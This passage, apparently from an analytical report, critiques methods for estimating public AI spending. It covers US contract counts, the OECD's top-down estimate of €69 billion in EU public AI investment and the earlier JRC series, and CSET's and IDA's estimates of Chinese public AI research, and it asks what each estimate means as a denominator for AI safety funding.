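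The annual total of $270 million is a sixth of the 2021 estimate of $1.6 billion, but this doesn't show that purchases fell. The lower figure adds up known prices, while the 2021 estimate applies a percentage to the whole equipment budget. The average contract with a known price was worth about $256,000, close to the figure for 2020, and the number of awards made between May and December rose by a fifth from 2023 to 2024. The $270 million total is well documented but certainly too low, and the $1.6 billion estimate could be too high or too low.

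### Whether purchases belong in the total

A ministry that buys chatbot licences for its staff is not funding research as the OECD defines it, but the developer may spend part of the money on its next model. Government demand can also influence what companies develop. Beraja and colleagues cite their earlier work on China, which found that government purchases of facial recognition played an important role in stimulating innovation.

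This is a good reason to measure purchases, but a weak reason to add them to research spending. The price of a licence also covers servers, customer support and profit, and the ministry has no say in how the developer uses the rest. If the developer spends sales revenue on research, statisticians normally record it as business-financed research, so counting the licence as public research would count the same money twice.

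Leaving out every contract would undercount research spending, because governments also use contracts to buy research, such as work on untested prototypes. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related products and services from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, and none was for a major weapons system. The paper concludes that many of the requests may be for experimental R&D.

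Industry codes are a poor way to find such contracts. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the first of the three counts, noted that most AI contract value was in professional, scientific and technical services. It described research and development as the core of that category and inferred that the market was still focused on research. But the category can also include a consultant's contract to help an agency install a chatbot. Separating research from other services requires reading the contracts.

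An analyst can choose between three rules:

| Rule | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grants only | University research, including medical or farming projects that use AI | Defence research under contract, and all purchases |
| Research by any route | Research grants, most OTAs, and contracts for research or prototypes | Licences, finished systems and routine services |
| All AI awards | Everything above, plus licences and finished systems | Only work that governments do with their own staff |

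The second rule is the best match for safety research because it sorts awards by what the money pays for. It also takes the most work, since neither Stanford HAI nor Brookings separates research contracts from other purchases. The first rule is a workable substitute when measuring US civilian agencies, which fund most of their outside AI research through grants, but it works badly for defence. The third is better suited to measuring how much public money goes to AI of any kind.

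In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, the choice makes little difference for the United States, because contracts and OTAs add only 16 percent to the grants. More recent purchases are large enough to matter. Denford and colleagues found $7.2 billion in obligations over 31 months, or about $2.8 billion a year, which is more than three times Stanford HAI's contracts and OTAs for 2024. Part of the gap may come from their looser search, which has no second check for relevance, and part from real growth in 2025 and early 2026, which Stanford HAI's series does not yet cover.

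The table below shows what the safety share would be if the US government spent a hypothetical $50 million a year on AI safety. The last two rows add Brookings' contracts, spread evenly over the 31 months, to the grants for 2024.

| What the total includes | Total per year | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $5.1bn | 1.0% |
| Grants, contracts and OTAs, from Stanford HAI | $5.9bn | 0.9% |
| Grants, plus obligations from Brookings | $7.8bn | 0.6% |
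| Grants, plus contract ceilings from Brookings | $40.6bn | 0.1% |

The last row shows that mistaking ceilings for spending would distort the share far more than counting purchases does. Denford and colleagues found that most of the potential value was in contracts that price each order separately, so agencies may never spend much of it.

The same rule has to apply to safety spending. If a government institute pays a company to run established tests on AI models, the payment belongs in the numerator only if the denominator includes purchases.

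## Estimates scaled from national accounts

Lists of projects and contracts leave out most of the work that governments do with their own staff. National accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product, include this work. They record what each industry in a country invests in research, software and equipment, but they have no separate figure for AI, so analysts have to make a top-down estimate. Fonteneau and colleagues used this approach to estimate that public AI investment in the European Union was €69 billion in 2023.

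### Ten kinds of spending and their AI shares

Fonteneau and colleagues start with ten kinds of spending in four groups. They give each one its own AI intensity coefficient. The averages in the table count every EU country equally.

| Group | Item | Coefficient | EU average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Pay of IT specialists | University places with AI content, divided by the number of IT specialists | 15.6% |
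| Skills | Pay of university teachers | AI programmes as a share of all degree programmes | 0.4% |
| Skills | Staff training | AI patents as a share of all patents | 3.1% |
| R&D | R&D | Midpoint between AI's share of patents and its share of scientific papers | 8.6% |
| Data and equipment | Computer hardware; software and databases; telecoms equipment | AI patents divided by patents in information and communication technology (ICT) | 27.9% |
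| Other intellectual property | Organisational capital; brands; product design | AI patents as a share of all patents | 3.1% |

Organisational capital is the knowledge inside an organisation about how to run itself, such as how to plan work and build teams.

The estimate for a country is then a sum:

AI investment = S₁ × a₁ + S₂ × a₂ + … + S₁₀ × a₁₀

Each S is the country's spending on one item, and each a is the coefficient for that item. Fonteneau and colleagues calculate the sum separately for the public and private sectors, then add up the results for the 27 countries. They use the same coefficients for both sectors, so they attribute the same share of software spending to AI in a tax office as in a bank.

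The estimate for Germany depends heavily on the choice of coefficient. AI accounts for 2.5 percent of German patents and 15.1 percent of German scientific papers. The published estimate of €10.8 billion for AI research uses the midpoint, 8.8 percent, which implies total research spending of about €123 billion. Using patents alone would give €3.1 billion, and using papers alone would give €18.5 billion.

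Using patents to scale purchases requires two further assumptions. Fonteneau and colleagues assume that if 20 percent of the software on the market contains AI, about 20 percent of software spending goes to AI. They also assume that AI's share of software patents matches its share of software products, so that 15 percent of patents means 15 percent of products. The method goes back to *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) by Nepelski and Sobolewski (2020). They called both assumptions "certainly quite strong" and warned that hype, for example, could push AI's share of demand above its share of supply.

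The spending data have gaps too, and most of them affect the public sector. Germany has no separate public-sector figure for hardware or telecoms equipment, so Fonteneau and colleagues applied the average public-private ratio of Austria and Sweden. For Poland they used Czech and Slovak ratios. They assumed university teachers' pay had not changed since 2021, and projected spending on brands, design and organisational capital from data ending that year.

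### What the €69 billion contains

The €69 billion is 26.86 percent of the combined public and private total of €257 billion, for which the published range is €220 billion to €294 billion. The public part breaks down as follows:

| Public spending on | Share of the €257 billion | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of IT specialists | 18.86% | €48.5bn |
| Software and databases | 3.09% | €7.9bn |
| R&D | 2.11% | €5.4bn |
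| Computer hardware | 1.07% | €2.7bn |
| Organisational capital, brands and design | 0.73% | €1.9bn |
| Telecoms equipment | 0.46% | €1.2bn |
| Staff training | 0.43% | €1.1bn |
| Pay of university teachers | 0.12% | €0.3bn |
| Total | 26.86% | €69.0bn |

Research makes up 8 percent of the public total, or €5.4 billion. Research, data and equipment together come to about €17.3 billion, which is closer to what people usually mean by investment. A hypothetical €50 million of safety research would be 0.9 percent of research spending, compared with 0.07 percent of the public total.

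The €5.4 billion is a percentage of all public research spending and does not correspond to any list of grants, so nobody can identify the safety research within it. A figure for safety spending, the numerator in any comparison, has to come from another source.

Most of the €48.5 billion would not count as investment in national accounts. When an organisation writes software for its own use, statisticians often value the software at a percentage of the IT specialists' pay, to reflect the time those specialists spend creating software that will last. The rest of the pay counts as a running cost. Fonteneau and colleagues count all the pay they attribute to AI as investment, arguing that AI is still immature and most work on it builds future capacity.

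That choice also leads to double counting. The figure for software and databases already includes software that organisations wrote for themselves, so it includes part of the pay of the people who wrote it. Research spending also includes researchers' salaries, and some researchers may be IT specialists. The paper doesn't describe any step to remove this overlap.

### How the method estimates IT specialists' pay

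The calculation begins with labour costs. Suppose public employees in a country work an average of 1,600 hours a year and cost their employers €30 an hour, or €48,000 a year each. If the public sector has 100,000 IT specialists, they cost €4.8 billion a year, and applying an AI share of 15 percent gives €720 million of AI investment.

The hourly cost is an average for all workers in a sector, not just IT specialists. The dataset also lacks hourly costs for public administration and defence, so Fonteneau and colleagues used costs in education and health for the whole public sector. The estimate therefore counts a programmer in a defence ministry at the average hourly cost of education and health workers.

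The AI share is harder to justify, because no official statistics count AI specialists by country. Fonteneau and colleagues divided the number of university places in programmes with AI content in 2020–21 by the number of employed IT specialists with a degree. If a country has 3,000 such places and 20,000 such specialists, the coefficient is 15 percent. The coefficient compares students with workers, and it would be the same if all those students later moved abroad or became teachers.

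The European Commission's *AI intensity in university places in the EU* explains that the count of university places includes only programmes taught at least partly in English. On that basis, Slovenia has no places with AI content at bachelor's level, while Romania and Estonia have the highest proportions in the EU. The Commission judged the effect of the teaching language "not negligible, but limited". That may be true for the EU as a whole, but the results for single countries are implausible. The coefficient is 56.8 percent for Romania and zero for Slovenia, so the estimate counts more than half of Romania's IT pay as AI investment and none of Slovenia's.

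Poland and France show how much the coefficient affects comparisons between countries. The published figures imply that total IT pay is about €134 billion in France, almost four times Poland's €35 billion. But the coefficient is 29.3 percent for Poland and 9.3 percent for France, so their AI pay is much closer, at €10.1 billion in Poland and €12.4 billion in France. Fonteneau and colleagues attribute Poland's high coefficient to its role as a centre for IT outsourcing and its growing tech workforce. The number of university places with AI content is a more direct explanation.

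The split of this pay between the public and private sectors is also in doubt. The headcount comes from *Employed ICT specialists by educational attainment level*, a table from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that sorts specialists by country and education but not by industry. Nepelski and Sobolewski had split the pay using labour force data on all professionals, including teachers and doctors. Fonteneau and colleagues considered that dataset but rejected it, and they don't explain what they used instead. They attribute €48.5 billion to the public sector and €52.8 billion to the private sector. The public figure seems too high for public administration, schools and hospitals.

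The calculation may have multiplied the full number of specialists by each sector's labour cost, which would produce two similar amounts and count every specialist twice. The published steps are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Total IT pay offers a rough check on the estimates. Dividing each country's AI pay by its coefficient gives about €640 billion for all IT pay in 2023, compared with Nepelski and Sobolewski's figure of €395 billion for 2018, which still included the United Kingdom. The Brussels Times' *ICT workforce hits 10 million in EU, growth slows sharply in 2025* reports 10.45 million IT specialists in the EU in 2025, and its growth rates imply about 9.7 million in 2023. The €640 billion is therefore about €66,000 per specialist. That is a believable cost for IT work, but the headcount includes people without degrees. If the estimate covers only graduates,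 as the coefficient does, the cost per person is much higher and double counting is more likely.

The possible error is large. If the public figure includes every specialist, but only one in five works in the public sector, correcting for this would lower the public part of the pay to about €10 billion and the public total from €69 billion to about €30 billion.

### "Public" as a set of industries

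Because Fonteneau and colleagues count three industries as public (public administration and defence, education, and health and social work), it makes no difference who owns an organisation or who pays for its work. Some spending therefore ends up in an unexpected place:

| Spending | Who owns or pays | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| AI research at a private university | A private foundation | Public |
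| Software for a commercial hospital chain | Shareholders | Public |
| AI research at a separate state research institute | The state | Private |
| A manufacturer's AI research under a government grant | The state, in part | Private |

The third case arises because industry statistics put organisations whose main activity is research in their own industry. Nepelski and Sobolewski wanted to count that industry as public, but the data on software, equipment and research were not detailed enough to separate it from other business services. They acknowledged that this slightly understated the public share. Similarly, a government's spending on testing AI models for safety would count as public if a ministry did the testing, but might count as private if the government set up a separate research institute to do it.

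University teachers are an exception to the split because the source combines public and private institutions. Fonteneau and colleagues assigned all of the teachers' pay to the public sector. To estimate AI's share of degree programmes, they also had to guess the number of programmes, so they multiplied the number of universities by 200. Neither shortcut matters much because the item comes to only €0.3 billion.

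The definition is convenient because national accounts in many countries use the same industries. Fonteneau and colleagues could therefore extend part of the method beyond the EU, though only to research, data and equipment. These are their figures for AI research in 2023:

| | All AI R&D | Public part | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €89.8bn | 26% | €23.4bn |
| European Union | €33.4bn | 16% | €5.4bn |
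| United Kingdom | €5.0bn | 43% | €2.1bn |
| Canada | €2.6bn | 46% | €1.2bn |
| Japan | €10.5bn | 11% | €1.2bn |

The US amount, €23.4 billion, is about six times the federal AI research budget that NITRD reports for fiscal year 2024. It covers research across the whole education industry, including private universities, regardless of who funds it. It also assumes that AI's share of public research equals its share of the country's patents and papers. The amount is therefore not an estimate of what the US government spends on AI research.

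Comparisons between countries have their own problems. Fonteneau and colleagues note that patent rules differ more between the EU and these countries than within the EU. A country that makes software easier to patent could get a higher AI coefficient without doing more AI work. Fonteneau and colleagues also convert currencies at market exchange rates. The paper's tables are the better source for the British figure, because the paper's text and the OECD web page presenting the results, *Measuring AI investment*, both put the United Kingdom at roughly €10 billion, twice the amount in the tables.

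### Tests of the coefficients

The patent data contain no AI patents for Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia, so their coefficients for hardware, software, telecoms equipment, training, brands, design and organisational capital are zero. As a result, IT specialists' pay makes up 96 percent of Romania's estimated AI investment. Slovenia also has no university places in the data, and its estimate is €69 million, compared with more than €1 billion for Estonia.

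Lithuania has the opposite problem, because its ratio of AI patents to ICT patents is 1.333, which makes its estimated spending on AI software higher than its spending on all software. The published estimate for AI software and databases is €1.74 billion, which implies a total of €1.30 billion for all software and databases. The ratio can exceed 1 because the patent researchers identified AI patents and ICT patents by separate rules, so an AI patent need not be an ICT patent. Four AI patents and three ICT patents would give Lithuania's ratio. The ratios for Croatia (0.5), Bulgaria (0.333) and Latvia (0.25) are also simple fractions, which suggests that some small countries' coefficients depend on a handful of patents.

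To reduce this dependence, Fonteneau and colleagues ran the calculation again with different coefficients. For data and equipment, for example, they averaged the patent ratio with the AI share of IT specialists. The EU total fell by 6 percent, to €242 billion, but some countries changed much more:

| | Main estimate | Alternative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | €3.8bn | €6.7bn | +77% |
| Germany | €59.2bn | €61.8bn | +4% |
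| France | €44.1bn | €36.7bn | −17% |
| Netherlands | €24.3bn | €19.5bn | −20% |
| Greece | €6.6bn | €4.3bn | −35% |
| Lithuania | €3.9bn | €2.5bn | −36% |
| EU | €257.0bn | €241.6bn | −6% |

The small change in the EU total is only limited reassurance, because the alternative run keeps the original coefficients for IT specialists' pay, research and university teachers' pay, which make up 52 percent of the total. The rest fell by 13 percent overall, with training more than tripling and organisational capital falling by 43 percent. The test is weaker still for the public sector, where the three unchanged items make up almost four-fifths of the €69 billion.

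The range of €220 billion to €294 billion also understates the uncertainty. Fonteneau and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between countries. Because the coefficients are small fractions, their standard deviations are small fractions too. For example, AI's share of all patents averages 3.1 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, or 0.024. Multiplying 3.1 percent by 0.976 and 1.024 gives a range of 3.0 to 3.2 percent. Adding and subtracting the standard deviation would give a range of 0.7 to 5.5 percent.

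The same happens with IT specialists' pay. The coefficients vary by about three-quarters of their average, but the calculation varies the pay by only about 12 percent in each direction. A range of one full standard deviation would be several times as wide as the published one. Even that would reflect only differences between countries, not the chance that patents or university places are a poor guide to spending everywhere.

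Estimated changes over time also depend on the coefficients. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate that from 2019 to 2023 AI investment grew by 142 percent in software and databases and 154 percent in telecoms equipment, but only 13 percent in research. They link the telecoms figure to a push for AI infrastructure, but a rising share of AI patents would increase it even if nobody bought more equipment. They attribute a 2023 dip in data and equipment investment largely to a fall in that share. The series also leaves out the pay of IT specialists and university teachers, because those coefficients exist for only one year, so it does not measure growth in the largest public item.

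Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They describe their results as "broad estimates" that should give an order of magnitude. They also say that the ranking of countries stays fairly stable when the coefficients change, and that the total looks high because they define AI investment broadly. They consider the method's openness a strength, and it is, since anyone can repeat most of the checks above with the published coefficients and results. It is more doubtful that the method gives a reliable order of magnitude, because an earlier version produced a total one-sixteenth the size.

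### The Joint Research Centre's earlier estimates

The Joint Research Centre estimated AI investment three times under the AI Watch programme. Nepelski and Sobolewski estimated €7.0–8.4 billion for 2018, including the United Kingdom. *2020 EU AI investments* gave €7.9–9.0 billion for 2019, excluding the United Kingdom. The last edition, *Estimating AI Investments in the European Union* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022), gave €12.7–16.0 billion for 2020. At the top of that range, €10.7 billion was private and €5.2 billion public.

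All three editions cover the same ten items and multiply each by an AI share, as the newer estimate does. The coefficients are very different:

| | JRC, for 2020 | Fonteneau and colleagues, for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of IT specialists' pay | 1.05% | 15.6% |
| AI share of hardware, software and telecoms equipment | 1.31% | 27.9% |
| AI share of training, brands, design and organisational capital | 0.2% | 3.1% |
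| AI share of university teachers' pay | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Total AI investment | €12.7–16.0bn | €220–294bn |
| Public part | €5.2bn | €69bn |

For IT specialists, Evas and colleagues compared AI graduates from 2015 to 2017 with all IT specialists, while the newer estimate uses places in programmes with AI content. For equipment and software, they applied AI's share of ICT patents worldwide to every country. Using the same share everywhere avoids the absurd results for Romania and Lithuania, but it also removes real differences between countries. Their patent data started in 2000 for the low estimate and 2010 for the high one. The newer estimate uses each country's patents from 2021 alone, when AI was a larger field. It also uses a different rule to identify AI patents.

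Growth in AI explains only a small part of the gap. Fonteneau and colleagues' published growth rates imply that their method would have put AI software and databases alone at about €28 billion in 2019. The JRC's last edition implies at most €12.5 billion for all ten items together that year. Most of the difference must therefore come from the coefficients.

The public total is especially sensitive to the coefficient for IT specialists. With a coefficient as low as the JRC's average, Fonteneau and colleagues' public pay item would shrink from €48.5 billion to about €3 billion, and their public total would be about €24 billion. The JRC's figure may be too low, since people can learn to work with AI without an AI degree. Neither study checked its coefficient against what IT specialists do.

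The JRC's own results changed when its method did. Evas and colleagues' figures imply €10.6–12.5 billion for 2019, about a third more than in the previous edition. One reason is that they added scientific papers to the estimate of AI research, because many AI techniques cannot be patented. Their public total for 2020 consists of €3.6 billion for skills, €1.0 billion for research, €0.6 billion for data and equipment, and a small remainder. Public research is about a fifth of the newer estimate, a much smaller gap than for the public total.

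Whether the EU has met its target of €20 billion a year also depends on the series used. The newer total of €257 billion is far above the target, but by the JRC's method the EU had reached only 64 to 80 percent of it in 2020. Analysts can only measure progress towards the target within one series, and the EU set the target in 2018, when estimates as large as the newer total were not in use.

### Updates and the 2025 accounting rules

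The OECD plans to update the estimates to 2024 and 2025 once the data are complete and is considering adding more countries. As of late November 2026, its page for the paper showed no new edition. Fonteneau and colleagues name China as a country they want to add, but the OECD has not published a figure for it. The closest equivalent is CSET's older estimate of Chinese public AI research, which also multiplies broad spending figures by assumed AI shares.

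National statistics offices may eventually provide a better starting point. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics. The new edition names AI as an asset, among intellectual property such as software and research. The task team behind the change proposed a class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems", with a separate line for AI inside it. The team's definition of AI covers programs that emulate human recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction.

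The team also proposed leaving data costs out of that line. The cost of producing training data belongs under data, which becomes a separate asset, and regular payments for data services count as running costs. If a health ministry spends €3 million on developing a diagnostic model, €2 million on assembling the scans to train it and €500,000 a year on a data feed, only the €3 million enters the AI line.

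Statisticians usually value software that an organisation makes for itself at its production cost plus a mark-up. Fonteneau and colleagues expect this to give low figures for AI, because a successful system can be worth far more than it cost. The figures will also be lower than the €257 billion because they will cover less. Computer hardware and research have their own lines in the accounts, and most IT pay will not count as investment.

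The first national estimates should appear by 2029 or 2030, and some countries may publish trial figures earlier. These estimates could also fix the definition of "public", because national accounts sort organisations by sector as well as by industry. If statistics offices publish AI assets by sector, analysts could separate government assets from those of private universities and hospitals. The AI figure would still be a poor denominator for safety research, because it will measure the AI systems that governments build or buy, while most research will appear under R&D with no AI label.

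## Estimates of China's public AI research spending

China's government does not appear to publish a total for AI research. The most detailed estimate, from a 2019 study by the Georgetown research centre CSET, is $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion for 2018. CSET's researchers wanted to test a much larger number then circulating in Washington.

### The $70 billion claim

Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief, gave an estimate of China's AI spending at a breakfast event in July 2018. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted her as putting "total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China" at $12 billion in 2017 and at least $70 billion by 2020, which would mean growth of about 80 percent a year. *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018) reported the same figures. The Air Force never published its method. The estimate was not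 limited to government money or to research, so it could include purchases such as a supermarket chain's smart cameras.

People who repeated the figure often left this out. MIT Technology Review said the number "floats around" Washington as the amount the Chinese government would spend. A 2019 opinion article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research, as if the two measured the same thing.

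CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, also gave a high estimate, writing that Chinese national and local government spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". It noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion. Like the Tianjin fund, these were announcements, not annual spending.

### CSET's calculation

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, started from the Ministry of Finance's accounts for 2018. Central and local governments together spent 832.7 billion yuan on science and technology that year, or about $121 billion at the study's exchange rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar. The accounts divide part of this money by type of activity, such as basic research, but not by technology. Acharya and Arnold therefore made a top-down estimate for each type of research:

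| | Spending in 2018 | AI share | AI research | CSET's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9bn yuan | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29bn | Low to moderate |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8bn yuan | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4bn | Low |
| Defence | 308.8bn yuan, about 60% of it R&D | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7bn | Very low |
| Total | | | $2.0–8.4bn | Very low |

Acharya and Arnold asked readers not to cite the component figures separately, because they calculated them only as inputs to a rough total. The figures are still useful for seeing which assumptions matter. Applied research and experimental development make up about 80 percent of the lower total and 64 percent of the upper one, so the result depends mainly on the assumed 3–10 percent share.

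Their conclusion was less precise than the range in the table. They judged, with low to moderate confidence, that China's government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, or at most closer to $10 billion. They had moderate to high confidence that it was not spending tens of billions a year.

They could be more confident about the upper limit because the government's reported R&D spending on all subjects was only about $63 billion. Not counting secret military research, spending $20 billion on AI would have taken almost a third of that money, leaving the rest for medicine, energy, space, farming and every other field.

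The range also cast doubt on the belief that China was far outspending the United States. The US government planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research in fiscal year 2020 and, by Bloomberg Government's count, $4 billion on defence AI research. Acharya and Arnold did not examine the American figures in depth, but they concluded that the two governments' spending was probably of the same order of magnitude.

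A range this wide seriously limits how precisely the share spent on safety can be estimated. If the Chinese government had spent $20 million on AI safety research in 2018, for example, that would have been 1.0 percent of the lower total and 0.24 percent of the upper one.

### How CSET found the AI shares

Acharya and Arnold estimated spending on basic AI research from the 2018 grants of the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main agency for research grants. They searched the grants' titles and abstracts in a commercial database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The search found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the $3.8 billion in the database. Some of the largest matches had little to do with AI.

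They then compared this result with NSFC's own subject categories. In its main grant programme, worth 11.15 billion yuan, NSFC spent 139 million yuan (1.2 percent) on AI and 219 million yuan on automation, for a combined 3.2 percent. AI terms also appeared in 3.2 percent of Chinese academic articles published that year. The three results are close enough to make 1–3 percent a reasonable range for basic research.

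The evidence for applied research is much thinner. Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programs, which pay for work on practical problems such as smart transport and industrial robots. They had no list of what these programmes had funded, so they read 40 calls for proposals, worth 13.6 billion yuan in total, which described 594 sub-projects. They applied two tests to the descriptions:

| Test | What qualified | Sub-projects | Share of sub-projects | Estimated share of money |
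|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Explicit mention of AI, data mining, or intelligent systems or control | 22 | 3.7% | 3% |
| Generous | Any mention of AI, "smart", "intelligent", robots or autonomy, even in the description of the whole programme | 85 | 14.3% | 13% |

The calls did not give a budget for each sub-project, so the last column assumes that each programme split its money equally among its sub-projects. If a programme offered 300 million yuan for ten sub-projects and two of them passed the test, the calculation counted 60 million yuan as AI spending.

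The strict test also looked for specific techniques, such as neural networks, but those terms matched nothing because the short descriptions rarely named a method. The test could therefore miss real AI work. The generous test could count too much, since much of the money it included was for robots or smart infrastructure and may have been spent mostly on hardware. For this reason, Acharya and Arnold used their judgement to lower the upper share from 13 to 10 percent. Keeping 13 percent would have raised the upper total from $8.4 billion to about $10 billion.

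The sample's dates also did not match the year of the estimate, 2018, well. The calls ran from October 2018 to August 2019, and projects usually received approval three to five months after a call, so most of the money in the sample would have been spent after 2018. If AI's share was rising, using these later calls would make the 2018 figure too high.

### Defence research

China does not publish a budget for military research, so Acharya and Arnold estimated it from spending with no stated purpose. The ministry had itemised 523.9 billion yuan of the 832.7 billion spent on science and technology, and they assumed that some of the remaining 308.8 billion was military.

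This approach came from Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, who had studied the central government's research spending in 2011. They attributed about 106 billion yuan of undisclosed science money to defence agencies and estimated that 57.5 percent of it went to R&D. Acharya and Arnold rounded this share to 60 percent and so estimated defence R&D at up to 185 billion yuan in 2018. They had no evidence that the military favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies did, so they assumed that 1–10 percent of this went to AI.

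Acharya and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that all of the undisclosed money was military. Only 88 billion yuan of it was central government spending, and Sun and Cao's argument did not cover local governments. They still included local money, partly because 88 billion yuan was less than Sun and Cao's figure for 2011 and they doubted that spending on military science had fallen. Counting only the central money would cut the upper figure for defence from $2.7 billion to about $0.8 billion, and the upper total to $6.4 billion.

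The Chinese Ministry of Finance's final accounts for 2022, *2022年全国一般公共预算支出决算表* (2023), have no line that names the National Key R&D Programs or the megaprojects, a set of large state technology projects. Some of the undisclosed money could therefore have funded ordinary civilian research.

But the estimate could also be too low. The same accounts list defence separately, as a single sum of 1,475 billion yuan with no breakdown. If the military pays for AI research from that budget, the estimate leaves it out. CSET's later study of military purchases cannot show whether the military does this, because the study excluded research.

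### The Institute for Defense Analyses' review

A few months after CSET's study, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US government, examined some of the same programmes in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*. They asked which Chinese spending could fairly be compared with the US government's civilian AI research. To qualify, money had to come from the central government, focus on AI, pay for R&D and be likely to be spent.

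They found $138 million for 2018:

| | Spending examined | AI research found | AI share | CSET's AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC | $3,250m | $32m | 1.0% | 1.1–3.2% |
| National Key R&D Programs | $3,325m | $24m | 0.7% | 3–13% |
| AI megaproject | $131m | $82m | 62% | Not used |

Colvin and colleagues described the $138 million as a lower bound for the programmes they examined, not as a national total. More than half of it comes from the AI megaproject, which had a budget of 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. Nobody outside the government knew how much each task received, so Colvin and colleagues divided the money evenly and counted the ten tasks that were mainly about AI. They assumed that the budget covered the projects' whole duration, usually three to five years for megaprojects, but did not spread it over those years, which would have reduced the amount for 2018.

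The two studies disagree most about the National Key R&D Programs. Colvin and colleagues had records of actual awards for 1,216 projects worth 22 billion yuan. A keyword search found 61 that might involve AI. After reading the descriptions, they classified only 11, worth 162 million yuan, as mainly about AI. Another 33, worth 610 million yuan, were in neighbouring fields such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. Many descriptions used the words "artificial intelligence" for work that had little or nothing to do with it.

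They sorted the projects by the categories that US agencies use in their NITRD budget reports, so their figure covers what NITRD calls core AI. This rule is stricter than the one in Colvin and colleagues' 2019 framework, which relied on AI labels, and it accounts for much of the gap with CSET. Counting all 44 projects raises the share from 0.7 to 3.5 percent, slightly above the 3 percent from CSET's strict test.

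The choice of definition changes the total considerably. Applying IDA's shares to the budget lines CSET used would give less than $0.5 billion for civilian AI research, compared with CSET's $1.7–5.7 billion. The lower figure is comparable only with the US figure for core AI, which was $654 million in the 2020 budget request, or about two-thirds of the US civilian AI total.

Even comparing matching categories is imperfect. NSFC grants cannot pay any of the lead researcher's salary, whereas grants from the American NSF can cover up to two months of it. The same project can look cheaper in China because part of its cost appears in a university's budget.

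### How far the review weakens CSET's estimate

Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate a national total from NSFC and the National Key R&D Programs. The two programmes accounted for only about 10 percent of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian R&D in 2018. Analysts had chosen them because they were known to fund AI, and they are unusually transparent because they award money through public competitions.

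The objection is much stronger for applied research than for basic research. CSET applied the AI share of NSFC's grants to public spending on basic research, and those grants made up 40 to 47 percent of that spending. The calls for proposals that CSET read were worth less than 4 percent of the money for applied research and experimental development, which accounts for most of the total.

The rest of the money may also go to different kinds of work. According to national statistics posted by the Panjin Municipal Government, research institutes received 57.4 percent of government R&D money in 2018, universities 24.4 percent and companies 12.3 percent. Many institutes receive steady funding without competing for it. The largest system of institutes, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had a budget of 170 billion yuan in 2023, about four times NSFC's. Neither study examined how the Academy divides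 its own budget between AI and other fields.

The estimate is probably too high because it relies on programmes known to fund AI, and AI's share is likely to be lower in others, such as a network of crop research stations. If so, the true total could be well below $2 billion. This bias does not support the claim that China was spending tens of billions.

CSET's upper total may also be too low, because the statistics posted by Panjin show another 119 billion yuan of public science spending in 2018 under budget headings that CSET did not use. If all of that were R&D and 10 percent went to AI, the upper total would rise by $1.7 billion, but it would still be far from what people took the general's number to mean.

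CSET's study is good evidence that China's public spending on AI research in 2018 was less than tens of billions of dollars. It is weak evidence for any particular figure below that, so using it to calculate the share spent on safety could easily give a result that is wrong by a factor of four or more.

### Newer figures

CSET's researchers said in 2019 that they planned to refine the estimate, but no one seems to have published a comparable figure for a later year. Luong (2024), speaking for CSET in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, gave the overall budgets of China's main research funders and examples of their AI work, such as six generative AI projects that NSFC planned to fund, but no total for AI research.

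Larger figures for China usually measure something other than public AI research. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported a Bank of America forecast that AI capital expenditure in China would reach $84–98 billion in 2025, including $56 billion from government. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres, and most of it is not research. Quoting the $56 billion as China's public AI research spending would repeat the mistake made with the $70 billion figure.

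Recorded Future, a security company, judged in 2025 that China's government-led funding for AI-related technologies probably exceeded that of US federal and state governments. That may be right, but the comparison covers more than research.

China's current science budget is easier to find, although the figures cover different levels of government. Liu's *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元*, a news report on Ministry of Finance data, put science and technology spending by all levels of government at 1,206 billion yuan in 2025, up 4.8 percent. Yicai's *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year* (2026) reported a 2026 budget of 426 billion yuan, up 10 percent, for the central government alone. Central budget targets leave out local budgets, as MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* points out. The central government accounts for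 only about a third of the total, so an analyst who treated its budget as the national figure would greatly understate public spending.

Another official figure, China's total R&D spending, is far too large to serve as an estimate of public AI research spending because it includes companies' own research. Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026) gives a total of 3.92 trillion yuan, or about $569 billion, for 2025. The government paid for less than 18 percent of China's R&D in 2022, according to Caixin Global (2025).

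### Rescaling the 2018 estimate

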